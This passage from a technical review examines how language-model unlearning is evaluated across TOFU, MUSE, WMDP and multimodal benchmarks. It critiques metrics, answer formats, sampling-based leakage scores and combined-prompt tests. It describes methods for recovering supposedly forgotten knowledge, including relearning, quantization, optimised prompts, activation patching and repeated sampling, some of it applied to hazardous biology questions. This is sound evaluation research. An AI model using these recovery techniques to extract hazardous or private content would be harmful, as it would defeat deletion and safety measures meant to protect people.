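*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar library for models that read both images and text. It compares ten methods, six from work on text and four specific to multimodal models, on MLLMU-Bench, where a model has to forget the people in 10% of a set of profiles with pictures. The overall score is the ordinary average of forget quality, utility and robustness to various attempts to recover the forgotten material.

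GradDiff and MIP-Editor, a multimodal method that edits selected paths of neurons, tied for first place with an average of 0.647 across three scores. With a harmonic mean of the same scores, MIP-Editor would stay first at 0.61 and GradDiff would fall to fifth at 0.59. GradDiff has the best forget quality, 0.781, but its utility is 0.400, compared with 0.451 for MIP-Editor. An ordinary average lets GradDiff's high forget quality make up for its low utility.

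The reference models raise a more serious doubt about whether the score measures unlearning. The original model, with no unlearning, scored 0.622 overall, beating three of the ten methods and finishing 0.025 behind the winners. The retrained model scored 0.638, below GradDiff, MIP-Editor and UNDIAL. On forget quality, the original model scored 0.687 and the retrained model 0.696. If learning the profiles changes the score by less than 0.01, the score can hardly measure whether a method has undone that learning. GradDiff scored 0.085 higher than the retrained model, which counts as over-unlearning on this scale too.

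The robustness score has a related weakness, because a model that can barely answer anything also reveals little under attack. Plain gradient ascent got the best robustness score, 0.881, but its utility was 0.066. Chen and colleagues warn that its robustness may partly reflect this general damage.

They tried 150 configurations in total, but the number per method ranged from 3 to 27. For each method they kept the model with the best average of forget quality and utility, measured on the same questions that they later reported. The winning score is therefore partly luck, and trying more configurations tends to inflate it more. Suppose that all configurations of a method were equally good and that chance moved each score by about 0.01. The best of 3 would then score about 0.008 too high on average, and the best of 27 about 0.020 too high. That difference of about 0.012 is larger than the 0.007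 between first and third place. Even if developers may tune on the forget set, that doesn't justify this selection, which also used held-out forget questions and general ability tests meant to measure how the model does on new material.

The text-based methods averaged slightly higher overall than the multimodal ones, at 0.623 against 0.613. The difference comes from one failure in each group, gradient ascent and SMFA (whose utility fell to 0.148). Without those two methods, the averages are 0.633 and 0.635, so the comparison gives no good reason to prefer either group.

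### What a shared protocol cannot settle

Teams that share a protocol and a library can still get different results. Dorna and colleagues gave NPO a privacy score of 0.06, which means its behaviour was far from the retrained model's. Gupta and colleagues used the same library and dataset but found NPO hard to distinguish from the retrained model, with a p-value of 0.942 for 20 authors. On their own membership inference measure, where zero is ideal, NPO scored 7.85, closer to zero than RMU or either prompt-based method. AltPO's results conflict in the same way.

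The results may differ for several reasons. One team used a model with one billion parameters, and the other used one with three billion. Their privacy measures differ, and their settings may as well. Dorna's team selected for strong forgetting, which can push a method past the retrained model. Each team reported results from only one original model. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time for NPO, so neither result can be taken as the method's normal behaviour.

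A shared library can also spread an error in one method to every comparison that uses the library, and the agreement between those comparisons will look like replication. The error in SSD's published code, for example, affected anyone who reused it. An independent implementation would be a better check than another run of the same code.

A protocol also can't determine whether the goal should be deletion or suppression. The score that includes privacy is the relevant one for a deletion request, and by that score GradDiff is the worst choice in the table. For a developer who only wants to suppress a dangerous procedure, GradDiff's score of 0.87 is a fair starting point. However, a fifth of the utility is a large loss, and the score doesn't measure whether someone who tries harder could still extract the procedure.

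## Testing the metrics on models with a known training history

A comparison of unlearning methods is only as reliable as its metrics, which are hard to check on unlearned models because nobody knows for certain what such a model has forgotten. Researchers can instead train new models, some with the forget set and some without it, and check whether a metric distinguishes the two groups. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics this way and used the results to choose the memorization measures for their ranking of methods.

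### Sixty models with and without the knowledge

The test used Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions about 20 invented authors. Thirty models were trained on the facts about these authors and thirty were not. The training texts varied within each group so that a metric couldn't do well just by reacting to their format. Some models in the first group learned the original answers, some learned rewordings, and some learned long biographies that Google's Gemini wrote from the same facts. The second group trained on TOFU's other 180 authors, and some of these models also trained on false answers to the forget questions or biographies of real celebrities. Each group had 30 models because it combined three kinds of data with five learning rates and two stopping points.

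A metric's faithfulness is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it, with ties counting as half. A perfect metric has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. With 30 models in each group, there are 900 pairs to compare. ROUGE's AUC of 0.79 is equivalent to ordering 711 of them correctly, and extraction strength's AUC of 0.92 is equivalent to ordering 828 correctly.

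Small differences in AUC mean little here. If all 60 models were independent, an AUC of 0.92 would have a standard error of about 0.04. But they are not fully independent, because the two stopping points come from the same training run.

Knowing how a model was trained also isn't quite the same as knowing what it learned. A model that made five passes over the data at the lowest learning rate may have learned few of the facts. A low score for that model would count against the metric even if the score was correct.

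### What the text-based metrics measure

Let x be a question and y its reference answer, with |y| tokens (words or parts of words). Exact memorization, the share of tokens predicted correctly, is:

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the model's most likely token at position i, given the question and the true earlier tokens. Extraction strength is stricter, because the model has to produce the whole remainder of the answer without further help:

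$$\text{ES} = 1-\frac{k}{|y|}$$

The number of opening tokens the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly is k. For ROUGE, in the form used for TOFU, the model answers freely. The score is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, divided by the length of the reference answer.

One of TOFU's answers is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", which has seven tokens if each word counts as one. If a model produces the whole sentence from the question alone, k = 0 and its extraction strength is 1. Another model might produce a different name after "The author's full name is" but complete "Yun-Hwa" once "Hsiao" is added to the prompt. It needs six tokens, so its extraction strength is 1 − 6/7, or about 0.14. If a model can't produce even the last word, k = 7 and its extraction strength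 is 0.

Suppose this last model answers "The author's full name is Lin Mei-Ling". The model has not learned the name, but its ROUGE score and exact memorization are both 5/7, or 0.71, because it has learned how such answers begin. A model that replies "That would be Hsiao Yun-Hwa" is correct but gets a ROUGE score of only 2/7, or 0.29.

Correct answers in unexpected words are a problem in practice too. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes unlearned models that scored close to zero on TOFU's usual metrics but still revealed the sensitive content in different words. It calls this "spurious unlearning" and uses another language model to grade the answers from 0 to 5.

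The truth ratio depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to a reworded correct answer and a similar false one, not on the text it writes. Both answers follow the same sentence pattern, so knowing the pattern doesn't help the model tell them apart. This may be why the truth ratio had the highest faithfulness of all the metrics, 0.95.

### Relearning and quantization as tests of a metric

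None of the 60 models went through unlearning, which might make knowledge undetectable by a metric without removing it. Dorna and colleagues therefore took about 400 unlearned models from eight methods and tried to bring the knowledge back. For each metric, they kept only models that had at least 80% of the original model's utility and whose score met the cut-off for forgetting. That cut-off was the score that best separated the two groups of 30.

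The first attempt was relearning, one further pass over the whole forget set, with the retrained model as the yardstick. If m is the score before and m′ the score after, with higher scores meaning more knowledge, a metric's robustness to relearning is:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{m'_{\text{retrained}}-m_{\text{retrained}}}{m'_{\text{unlearned}}-m_{\text{unlearned}}},\,1\right)$$

Suppose a metric rises from 0.05 to 0.15 for the retrained model and from 0.05 to 0.25 for an unlearned one. The unlearned model gained twice as much from the same training, so R is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. It probably still had some of the knowledge, which the initial score of 0.05 did not reflect.

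The second was quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, in this case four. Quantization adds no information about the authors, so the score shouldn't rise at all:

$$Q=\min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\,1\right)$$

Dorna and colleagues print this fraction inverted, which would reward a metric whose score jumped after quantization, but their explanation makes the intended direction clear. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) gives the fraction as above. The metric's robustness is the harmonic mean of R and Q, and its overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

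| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Probability of reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Probability of original answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
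| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| LOSS (membership inference) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength ranks first because it scores well on nearly every criterion, although two other metrics in the table score slightly higher on faithfulness. Dorna and colleagues still conclude in their slides that "no metric is truly faithful or robust".

Robustness means little by itself. The probability of a reworded answer has the best relearning score, 0.98, but the worst faithfulness, 0.71. A metric that barely changes with what a model knows will also barely change when the model relearns something, so it will look robust.

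LOSS showed the opposite pattern. This attack treats a low training loss on an example as a sign that the model trained on it. It separated the two groups of models very well, but its score often rose after quantization. Part of that weakness may come from the formula. Lee and colleagues describe the score as a raw AUC for telling forgotten examples from unseen ones, so 0.5 is ideal and a lower score also distinguishes the two. If quantization moved a model from 0.25 to 0.5, Q would be only 0.5, as though knowledge had come back, even though the attack could no longer tell the examples apart.

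### What happened when others repeated the test

Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics on one small model and one set of invented authors, and they acknowledge that the findings need extending to other settings. Two later teams ran similar tests. Lee and colleagues kept the same model, forget set and sizes of group but made 150 unlearned models of their own. Chen and colleagues moved to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, and to the profiles with pictures in MLLMU-Bench. The overall scores were:

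| Metric | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.88 | – |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.78 | – |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Probability of original answer | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| LOSS | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

On TOFU, extraction strength was again the best of the original 12 metrics. ROUGE was the worst metric in this table in the tests by Lee's team but the best in those by Chen's team. Among all 13 metrics Chen's team tested, it came second to BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with the reference answer.

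The three teams used different formulas, which explains some of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues objected that the original ones penalise a score only for rising. Quantization can damage a model's writing and lower its ROUGE score, for example, and the original formula treats that as perfect stability. Their versions penalise movement in either direction:

$$Q=1-\frac{|m'-m|}{|m'|+|m|},\qquad R=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}-\Delta_{\text{retrained}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}|+|\Delta_{\text{retrained}}|}$$

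Δ is the change in score after relearning. ROUGE's relearning score fell from 0.48 to 0.20 and the truth ratio's from 0.43 to 0.23. But the new formula gives a metric a higher score than the old formula did when the unlearned model regains knowledge faster than the retrained one. In the earlier example, where the unlearned model gained 0.20 and the retrained one 0.10, R rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The fall must therefore come from models that recovered more slowly than the retrained one, which the old formula didn't penalise, or from the different set of unlearned models.

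Chen and colleagues changed the quantization test, making it much easier to pass. They use the ratio of forgetting scores, which rise as knowledge falls. Suppose quantization doubles a model's knowledge score from 0.05 to 0.10. The original formula gives 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. If the forgetting score is one minus the knowledge score, their formula gives 0.90/0.95 = 0.95. Nearly all their metrics score above 0.9 on quantization, so the high totals in the last column don't show that metrics work better on models with images. Their original model also had little more knowledge of the forgotten people than the retrained one, so there was little for relearning to restore.

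Robustness also depends on which attacks the testers try. Dorna and colleagues tried a third attack, which reads the model's activations at layer 11 of 16 directly through the output layer of a retrained model. The resulting models did so badly on every metric that the team left this test out. A more careful method can find knowledge in the inner layers, so this result doesn't show that they held none.

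Lee and colleagues copy the unlearned model's activations at one layer into the original model, which then processes them as usual. If the original model can still predict the key words of the answer, the knowledge was still in those activations. They do the same with the retrained model's activations and compare the two losses of predictive power:

$$\text{erased at one layer}=\frac{\text{loss with the unlearned model's activations}}{\text{loss with the retrained model's activations}}$$

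They limit this fraction to between 0 and 1 and average it over layers, giving more weight to layers where the retrained model's activations cause a larger loss. The resulting Unlearning Depth Score is 0 for intact knowledge and 1 for knowledge erased to the retrained model's level. For one IdkDPO model and the answer "historical fiction", reading the layers directly suggested that unlearning had erased 80% of the knowledge, but the new score was 21%. The refusal training had apparently rearranged the activations so that the output layer could no longer read them, although the original model's later layers still could.

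This score had a faithfulness of 0.97 and a robustness of 0.93, beating all 19 others in the comparison. But its inventors also wrote the robustness formulas, and nobody has tested it outside TOFU. It also can't detect over-unlearning, because it is capped at 1.

Metrics also influence which models a team compares. Lee and colleagues included privacy when choosing each method's settings, and their best NPO model had a privacy score of 0.88. Dorna and colleagues left privacy out at that stage, and theirs scored 0.06. The two teams tried somewhat different settings, but the choice of selection rule seems to explain much of the gap.

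### Comparing whole output distributions

Every metric so far starts from a chosen example or reference answer, as does TOFU's forget quality. Its p-value is computed from truth ratios, which depend on the particular right and wrong answers in the suite.

In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to try to make a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on TOFU forget two authors. They report forget quality as a base-10 logarithm, so 0 is ideal. It improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still repeated, word for word, answers it was meant to forget, including that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When the team replaced the suite's reworded answers with the original ones, forget quality dropped to −31.05.

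A value of −5.03 means a p-value of about 0.00001, which is still a clear failure by TOFU's threshold of 0.05. The example therefore shows that the score can improve enormously with little sign of forgetting, but it doesn't show that the model passed the test. The −31.05 doesn't fit the description, because it would require a p-value smaller than the test can produce. Two authors have 40 questions in total, and with 40 truth ratios from each model the smallest possible p-value is $2/\binom{80}{40}$, or about 2 × 10⁻²³. The repeated answers are good evidence despite these problems with the figures.

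Cho and colleagues propose comparing everything the two models might say. Their metric, FADE, samples 100 answers per question from each model and checks how likely the other model finds them:

$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ret}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{ret}}(y|x)}{p_{\text{unl}}(y|x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{unl}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{unl}}(y|x)}{p_{\text{ret}}(y|x)}\right]$$

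Here $p_{\text{ret}}$ and $p_{\text{unl}}$ are the probabilities under the retrained and unlearned models. The first term is large if the unlearned model no longer gives answers that the retrained model would give. The second is large if the unlearned model gives answers that the retrained model wouldn't. FADE is zero when the two distributions are identical.

For example, a retrained model can only guess the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. Its most likely answer, a professional videographer, had a probability of about 0.30. In two more retrained models that differed only in their random seeds, the probability of that answer was about 0.06 and 0.002. Because retrained models can differ this much, Cho and colleagues use the FADE between them as the practical target instead of zero. In the NPO model, the videographer answer was about 24 billion times less likely than in the first retrained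 model.

None of the five methods tested came close to the target. NPO and DPO levelled off far above it, while gradient ascent and GradDiff moved further from the retrained model as unlearning went on. Inverted hinge loss achieved nearly ideal forget quality on the largest forget set and preserved the model's utility. But when asked about the father's profession, the model only repeated the word "the". The truth ratio can miss this kind of collapse for the same reason that it hardly changes for a model that refuses every question.

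The team found a similar pattern in image generators that had to forget a painter's style. A classifier recognised none of the images from one method, ESD, as Monets, which is a perfect score on the usual metric. ESD's FADE was 180.9, up from 84.4 before unlearning, whereas two retrained models differed by only 0.27. When asked for a Monet, the retrained models painted consistently in some other style, while ESD's images had hardly any style. Someone could notice the difference and work out which painter the developer had removed.

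FADE measures distance from the retrained model, not remaining knowledge. The gradient ascent model answered the question about the father by repeating "narratives", which is extremely far from anything a retrained model would say but reveals none of the facts. A polite refusal also raises FADE, though it may be what a developer wants from suppression. A high value is therefore good evidence against a claim of deletion but weak evidence that anyone could recover the facts. Extraction strength is more useful for judging whether they could.

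Cho and colleagues also ran every method on TOFU with the same learning rate and for the same five passes. Because tuning changes these methods so much, a lower learning rate or fewer passes might have brought some of them closer to the retrained model. FADE would be a natural score for choosing these settings when an experiment includes a retrained model.

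## Changing the answer format and the number of answers sampled

Before scoring an answer, the tester has to decide what counts as the model's answer. A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and the tester can turn these into a reply in several ways. The choice can double a score or reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods, even though the model and the question stay the same.

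### Three ways to read one answer

An invented example is the question "What colour is the lighthouse at Port Ellery?", with the options A. Red, B. White, C. Green and D. White with a red band. The right answer is green.

WMDP's software uses letter scoring, which gives the model the question and all four options and counts the most probable letter as its answer. Suppose the correct answer is C, and an unlearned model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.01. The model gets the point, although 89% of the probability went to tokens that aren't option letters.

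With text scoring, the model sees only the question, and the tester compares the wording of the options. Long options would always lose on total probability, so the usual score is the average log probability per token:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a}\frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a\,|\,\text{question})$$

If "Green" is one token with a probability of 0.04, it scores −3.2. If "White with a red band" is five tokens with a total probability of 0.001, it scores −6.9/5, or −1.4. Assuming the other two options score lower, the longer answer, D, has the highest score and the model is marked wrong, even though it is 40 times as likely to write "Green".

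With free generation, the model writes a reply, and a person or another program judges it. If the model writes "The lighthouse stands at the harbour mouth", it hasn't answered the question, so the same model has now been right once and wrong twice. The formats can also disagree in the other direction. If unlearning disturbs only the choice of letter, the model may pick B but then write that the lighthouse is green.

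A model can also score well in some formats with little knowledge of the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models pretrained without hazardous biology texts, found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. The usual 25% guessing baseline is therefore too low for a model that uses such clues. The study made a stricter set of 868 questions by dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a text-scored set of 1,076 questions, leaving out items such as "All of the above" that make sense only when every option is shown.

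The better safeguard differed between the two sets. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does, did slightly better on multiple choice. Filtering the pretraining data did slightly better on text scoring, where accuracy fell to chance. One possible reason is that the filtered models could still use clues in the options when these were shown side by side.

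### The same prompt, scored twice

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. With the same optimised prompt placed before WMDP's biology questions, an unlearned model's accuracy was 53.9% by option letter and 26.3% by free generation. The prompt may have supplied some of the answers, so these figures are more useful for comparing formats than for estimating what the model knew.

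The gap is partly an effect of guessing. A model without the relevant knowledge gets about 25% by choosing letters but close to zero by writing freely. If the model could answer a share s of the questions and guessed the rest at random, then s + (1 − s)/4 = 0.539, so s is about 0.39. If it guessed as well as the longest-option rule does, s would be only about 0.15, which is below the free-generation score. It is also unclear how the free-generation score of 26.3% was measured. The paper's text describes the task as open-ended generation, but a chart caption calls it "maximum text generation", which could mean text scoring. In that case, 26.3% would be little better than chance.

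Feng and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, on 100 biology questions, using Zephyr-7B. They measured how often a short added string could get the right answer from each model. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, both methods lowered the success rate slightly. When the right letter had to be the most probable of all tokens, both lowered it a lot, RMU slightly more. In free generation, RMU lowered the success rate, but NPO raised it above the original model's.

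NPO looks better on another measure from the free-generation test, which divides the length of an answer by the length of the shortest string that produces it. A lower ratio means the answer is harder to extract. The median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 for NPO and 1.25 for RMU, so by this measure NPO did make the typical answer harder to extract. The result for NPO therefore depends on the measure used, even within one answer format.

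Letter scoring is still common. *EvoMU* (2026) takes the most likely option as the model's answer on both WMDP and MMLU, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) does the same on WMDP. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) also pairs WMDP accuracy with MMLU accuracy. *EvoMU* reports forgetting as one minus accuracy, so a model that does worse than guessing gets a better score than one that guesses, as with the memorization score on TOFU.

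### Twelve methods with written answers

The largest comparison of answer formats on WMDP is in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The team, which includes inventors of SimNPO, applied twelve methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct and measured forgetting by both letter scoring and written answers. A written answer counts as remembered if it implies the correct one, according to a language model trained to detect whether one text implies another.

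The team also measured utility in both formats. It used MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA for multiple choice, and IFEval and GSM8K for written output. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Family | Methods | Forgetting | Forgetting and utility together | Best in family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push outputs away from the original model's | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM | Generally best in both formats | Third | SimNPO |
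| Disturb activations | RMU, RR, RMU+LAT, TAR | Second by letter | First | RMU |
| Train refusals | ELM, DPO, IDK+AP | Worst by letter, very mixed in writing | Second | DPO |

The family of unlearning methods that forgets the most ranks last when the ranking also includes utility. The outputs of NPO and RMU show why. Their WMDP accuracies were almost the same, at 28% and 27%, and on one sample question both switched from the right letter to the same wrong one. When they had to write out the answer instead of choosing a letter, NPO repeatedly produced the fragment "@nate" and RMU produced a nonsensical sentence.

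NPO and RMU produced quite different scores for the answer letters. NPO pushed all four letters down to nearly the same low score, while meaningless tokens rose to the top. RMU kept scores similar to the original model's but changed their order. NPO's damage spread to other tasks, and NPO did much worse than RMU on the written utility tests.

Fan and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests hide this damage, but their figures only partly support that. They describe NPO's multiple-choice utility as similar to RMU's, but NPO scored 46% on MMLU and RMU scored 60%, so the damage was visible on a multiple-choice test. The DPO results support their conclusion better. DPO looked no better than the methods in NPO's family on MMLU, which helps explain why researchers saw little use for it, but it stayed close to the original model on IFEval and GSM8K.

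Despite its name, the written test of forgetting, "Open-QA", also gave the model options to choose from. Each prompt began with two worked examples in a form such as "C. tiger", so that the model would answer with one of the listed options. This tested whether the model could write down an option it saw, not whether it would explain the subject to someone who asked about it without offering any options. The paper gives exact scores for NPO and RMU but only plots most of the others, so small differences in rank within a family are hard to judge.

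### The worst of k answers

Most tests that let the model write its own answer use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same reply every time. Chatbots usually sample each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a user who asks again may get a different reply.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argued that tests should also sample answers. The published model meant to have forgotten Harry Potter appeared to leak nothing under greedy decoding. They sampled its answers repeatedly and calculated an upper limit on the chance that the next answer would leak. This limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

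An upper limit on the leak rate is useful because a model may still leak in later answers even if none of the sampled ones did. If 100 sampled answers contain no leak, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 50 further answers would contain at least one leak 78% of the time. The limit also depends on how many answers the tester samples, so it can be high even when none of them contains a leak.

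Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, score the worst answer directly. If $S_1$ to $S_k$ are the leakage scores of k independent answers to one question, each between 0 and 1, then:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\right]$$

When an answer either leaks or doesn't, and leaks with probability q, this becomes:

$$\text{leak@}k=1-(1-q)^k$$

If each answer to a question has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 50 answers is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The same calculation can fail for a 5% average over a whole test. If one question in twenty leaks every time and the rest never do, the average is 5% but leak@50 is also only 5%.

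To estimate the score, the team samples n = 200 answers per question and counts the c that leak:

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of k answers that contain no leak. Using every group gives a steadier estimate than drawing k answers once. In 25 repeats on one TOFU model, the standard deviation at k = 128 was 0.007, which doesn't include variation between training and unlearning runs.

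On TOFU, the average leak rate hardly changes when the tester switches from greedy decoding to sampling. For NPO, it rose from 19.0% to 20.5% of answers. But the rate moved in opposite directions for two groups of questions. Questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%. A user who can ask repeatedly benefits from the first change and loses little from the second. The ranking of methods can also change with the number of answers sampled, k. Two methods, LoUK and BLUR-NPO, had swapped ranks by k = 128.

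The leakage score on MUSE is ROUGE, and the results below use unrestricted sampling. BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that treats forgetting and retention as two linked optimisation problems.

| Model | News, k = 1 | News, k = 8 | News, k = 128 | Books, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.97 | – |
| SimNPO | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| GradDiff | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
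| BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

Every method looks like an improvement on the original model when one answer is sampled per question, but three of the four are nearly level with it when 128 are sampled. On the news articles, sampling more answers removes most of the benefit, but the methods rank in the same order with 1 answer as with 128. The ranking is different on the books, where BLUR-NPO drops from first to third of four and GradDiff leaks nothing.

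A very rare leak can still matter when this many answers are sampled. One news question asked the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which was £45.50. Apparently only two of 500 sampled answers (0.4%) gave it, but at that rate a set of 128 answers would contain at least one leak about 40% of the time. The first digit was the main obstacle. The model gave "4" a probability of 0.18 after the pound sign, but gave the final zero a probability of 0.86 after "£45.5".

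### Lucky guesses

leak@k counts some answers that the model did not remember. On TOFU, the retrained model's score rose from 0.169 at k = 1 to 0.622 at k = 128. With 128 tries, it can guess many answers, such as an author's gender or the genre of their books, and the automatic judge may also make mistakes. A method that scored 0.62 at k = 128 would therefore have no detectable leakage beyond the retrained model's, although its raw score looks very bad.

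MUSE has the same problem. One question asks for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666. In its worst of 64 answers, the retrained model gave the correct number, 669. It may have guessed or learned this from some other text, but it didn't learn it from the forget set. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat such answers as failures, but a claim about deletion needs the difference between the unlearned and retrained models at the same k.

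Guessing is an even bigger problem with multiple choice. A model that picks one of four letters at random on each try has a leak@8 of 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. RMU's leak@k on WMDP rose with k under unrestricted sampling, but random choices could produce much of that rise. NPO's stayed at 26% for every k, which means only that repeated tries didn't change which questions it got right.

Written answers are better evidence here. When a language model graded them, RMU again leaked more as k grew, while NPO stayed near zero because it wrote gibberish. The team also added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and scored the options by their text. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, RMU 62.5% and NPO 94.2%. Unlearning had made the biological terms improbable, and the apology was the only option made up entirely of ordinary words, so the result probably doesn't mean that NPO had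 learned to admit ignorance.

The sampling settings matter as much as k. Temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across tokens, and top-p limits each choice to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed almost flat up to k = 128, even at a temperature of 1. This is expected because whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.2, it is the only one left to choose, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. A company can enforce such a setting on its own service, but not on copies of the model that people download.

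### Matching the test to the use

Feng and colleagues recommend testing a model in the ways people will use it and reporting results for several answer formats side by side. For a public chatbot, the natural test is free generation with the service's own sampling settings and k set to the number of tries a determined user could make. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes plain sampling as one of its standard ways to recover forgotten material.

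Scoring the worst sampled answer makes sense when a single appearance of the information does harm, as with a copyrighted passage or someone's medical history. It is less suitable when a user wants a fact and can't check it, because someone who gets 64 different bus numbers still doesn't know which one is right. The user needs the correct answer to be more common than any wrong one. If the correct answer appears in 5% of answers and no wrong answer appears in more than 1%, a user who takes the most common of a few hundred answers will nearly always find it. If the correct answer still appears in 5% but one wrong answer appears in 30%, the same user will be misled, although leak@k is equally high in both cases.

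Letter scoring suits software that uses only the chosen letter, and models whose token probabilities outsiders can read. It also detects knowledge behind a refusal, as with the model that answers every prompt with "I don't know". A high score on questions the model can't answer from the options alone is good evidence that knowledge remains, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it is gone, because NPO got a low score by damaging the model's ability to answer. Text scoring avoids clues from the other options and works for models not trained to follow instructions, but the adjustment for length can determine the result.

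None of these formats tests a model that can look things up. *Deep Ignorance* did so with 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a passage that contained the answer. Models pretrained on filtered data answered well using the passage, while models with circuit breaking mostly could not. Circuit breaking would therefore be the better choice for a product that searches the web, although filtering did better when the model had to answer from memory and the tester scored its text.

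## Changing the test questions and the retain set

The usual suites test forgotten and retained material in separate questions. Each TOFU question is about one invented author, and WMDP's retain questions come from exams that mostly have nothing to do with weapons. A method can score well on these suites by training the model to tell the two kinds of question apart, but then fail on real prompts that combine forgotten and retained material.

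### Two questions in one prompt

Thaker and colleagues tried this on TOFU by joining two of its questions. One of their prompts asks for the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should forget) and then for the author born in Accra on 17 July 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should remember). Adding the question about Abilov should be harmless, because it doesn't change the right answer to the question about Ampomah. It was harmless for the retrained model, which named Ampomah correctly and, having never been trained on Abilov, wrote only that the author from Astana was renowned for historical fiction.

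The unlearned models treated the prompt as a single unit. A model with refusal training replied "I'm not sure I can help with that" and answered neither part. ECO leaves the weights unchanged and uses a classifier to detect prompts about forgotten material, then corrupts the numerical representation of those prompts before the model processes them. Its classifier mistook the joint prompt for a retain question, so the model named both authors.

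Across the whole test, both methods did well on retained questions asked alone but much worse on the same questions in pairs, usually because the model refused to answer either one. Gradient ascent's scores hardly changed, but its answers were already worse when the questions were asked alone. The scoring may slightly exaggerate the losses. When a reply didn't separate its two answers, the team compared the whole reply with the one correct answer, which lowers the precision part of the score even if the reply contains the right name.

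Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with Thaker's, extended the test to four suites in the BLUR benchmark. For example, they joined a question about the Mirror of Erised in *Harry Potter* to one about Iorek Byrnison's kingdom in another series of novels. Each cell gives the ROUGE score for the retained question alone and then in a pair, with the original model's answer to that question as the reference. SCRUB, the third method, trains a model to depart from the original on the forget set and imitate it elsewhere.

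| Suite | Gradient ascent | NPO | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 0.32 → 0.31 | 0.52 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.28 |
| *Who's Harry Potter* | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| WMDP | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.33 → 0.10 |
| RWKU | 0.25 → 0.09 | 0.19 → 0.05 | 0.33 → 0.11 |

The stability of gradient ascent replicated only on TOFU, and even there it was no great advantage. With an extra term that keeps its outputs on retain data close to the original model's, gradient ascent fell from 0.59 to 0.38, a large loss that still left it ahead of the plain version's 0.31.

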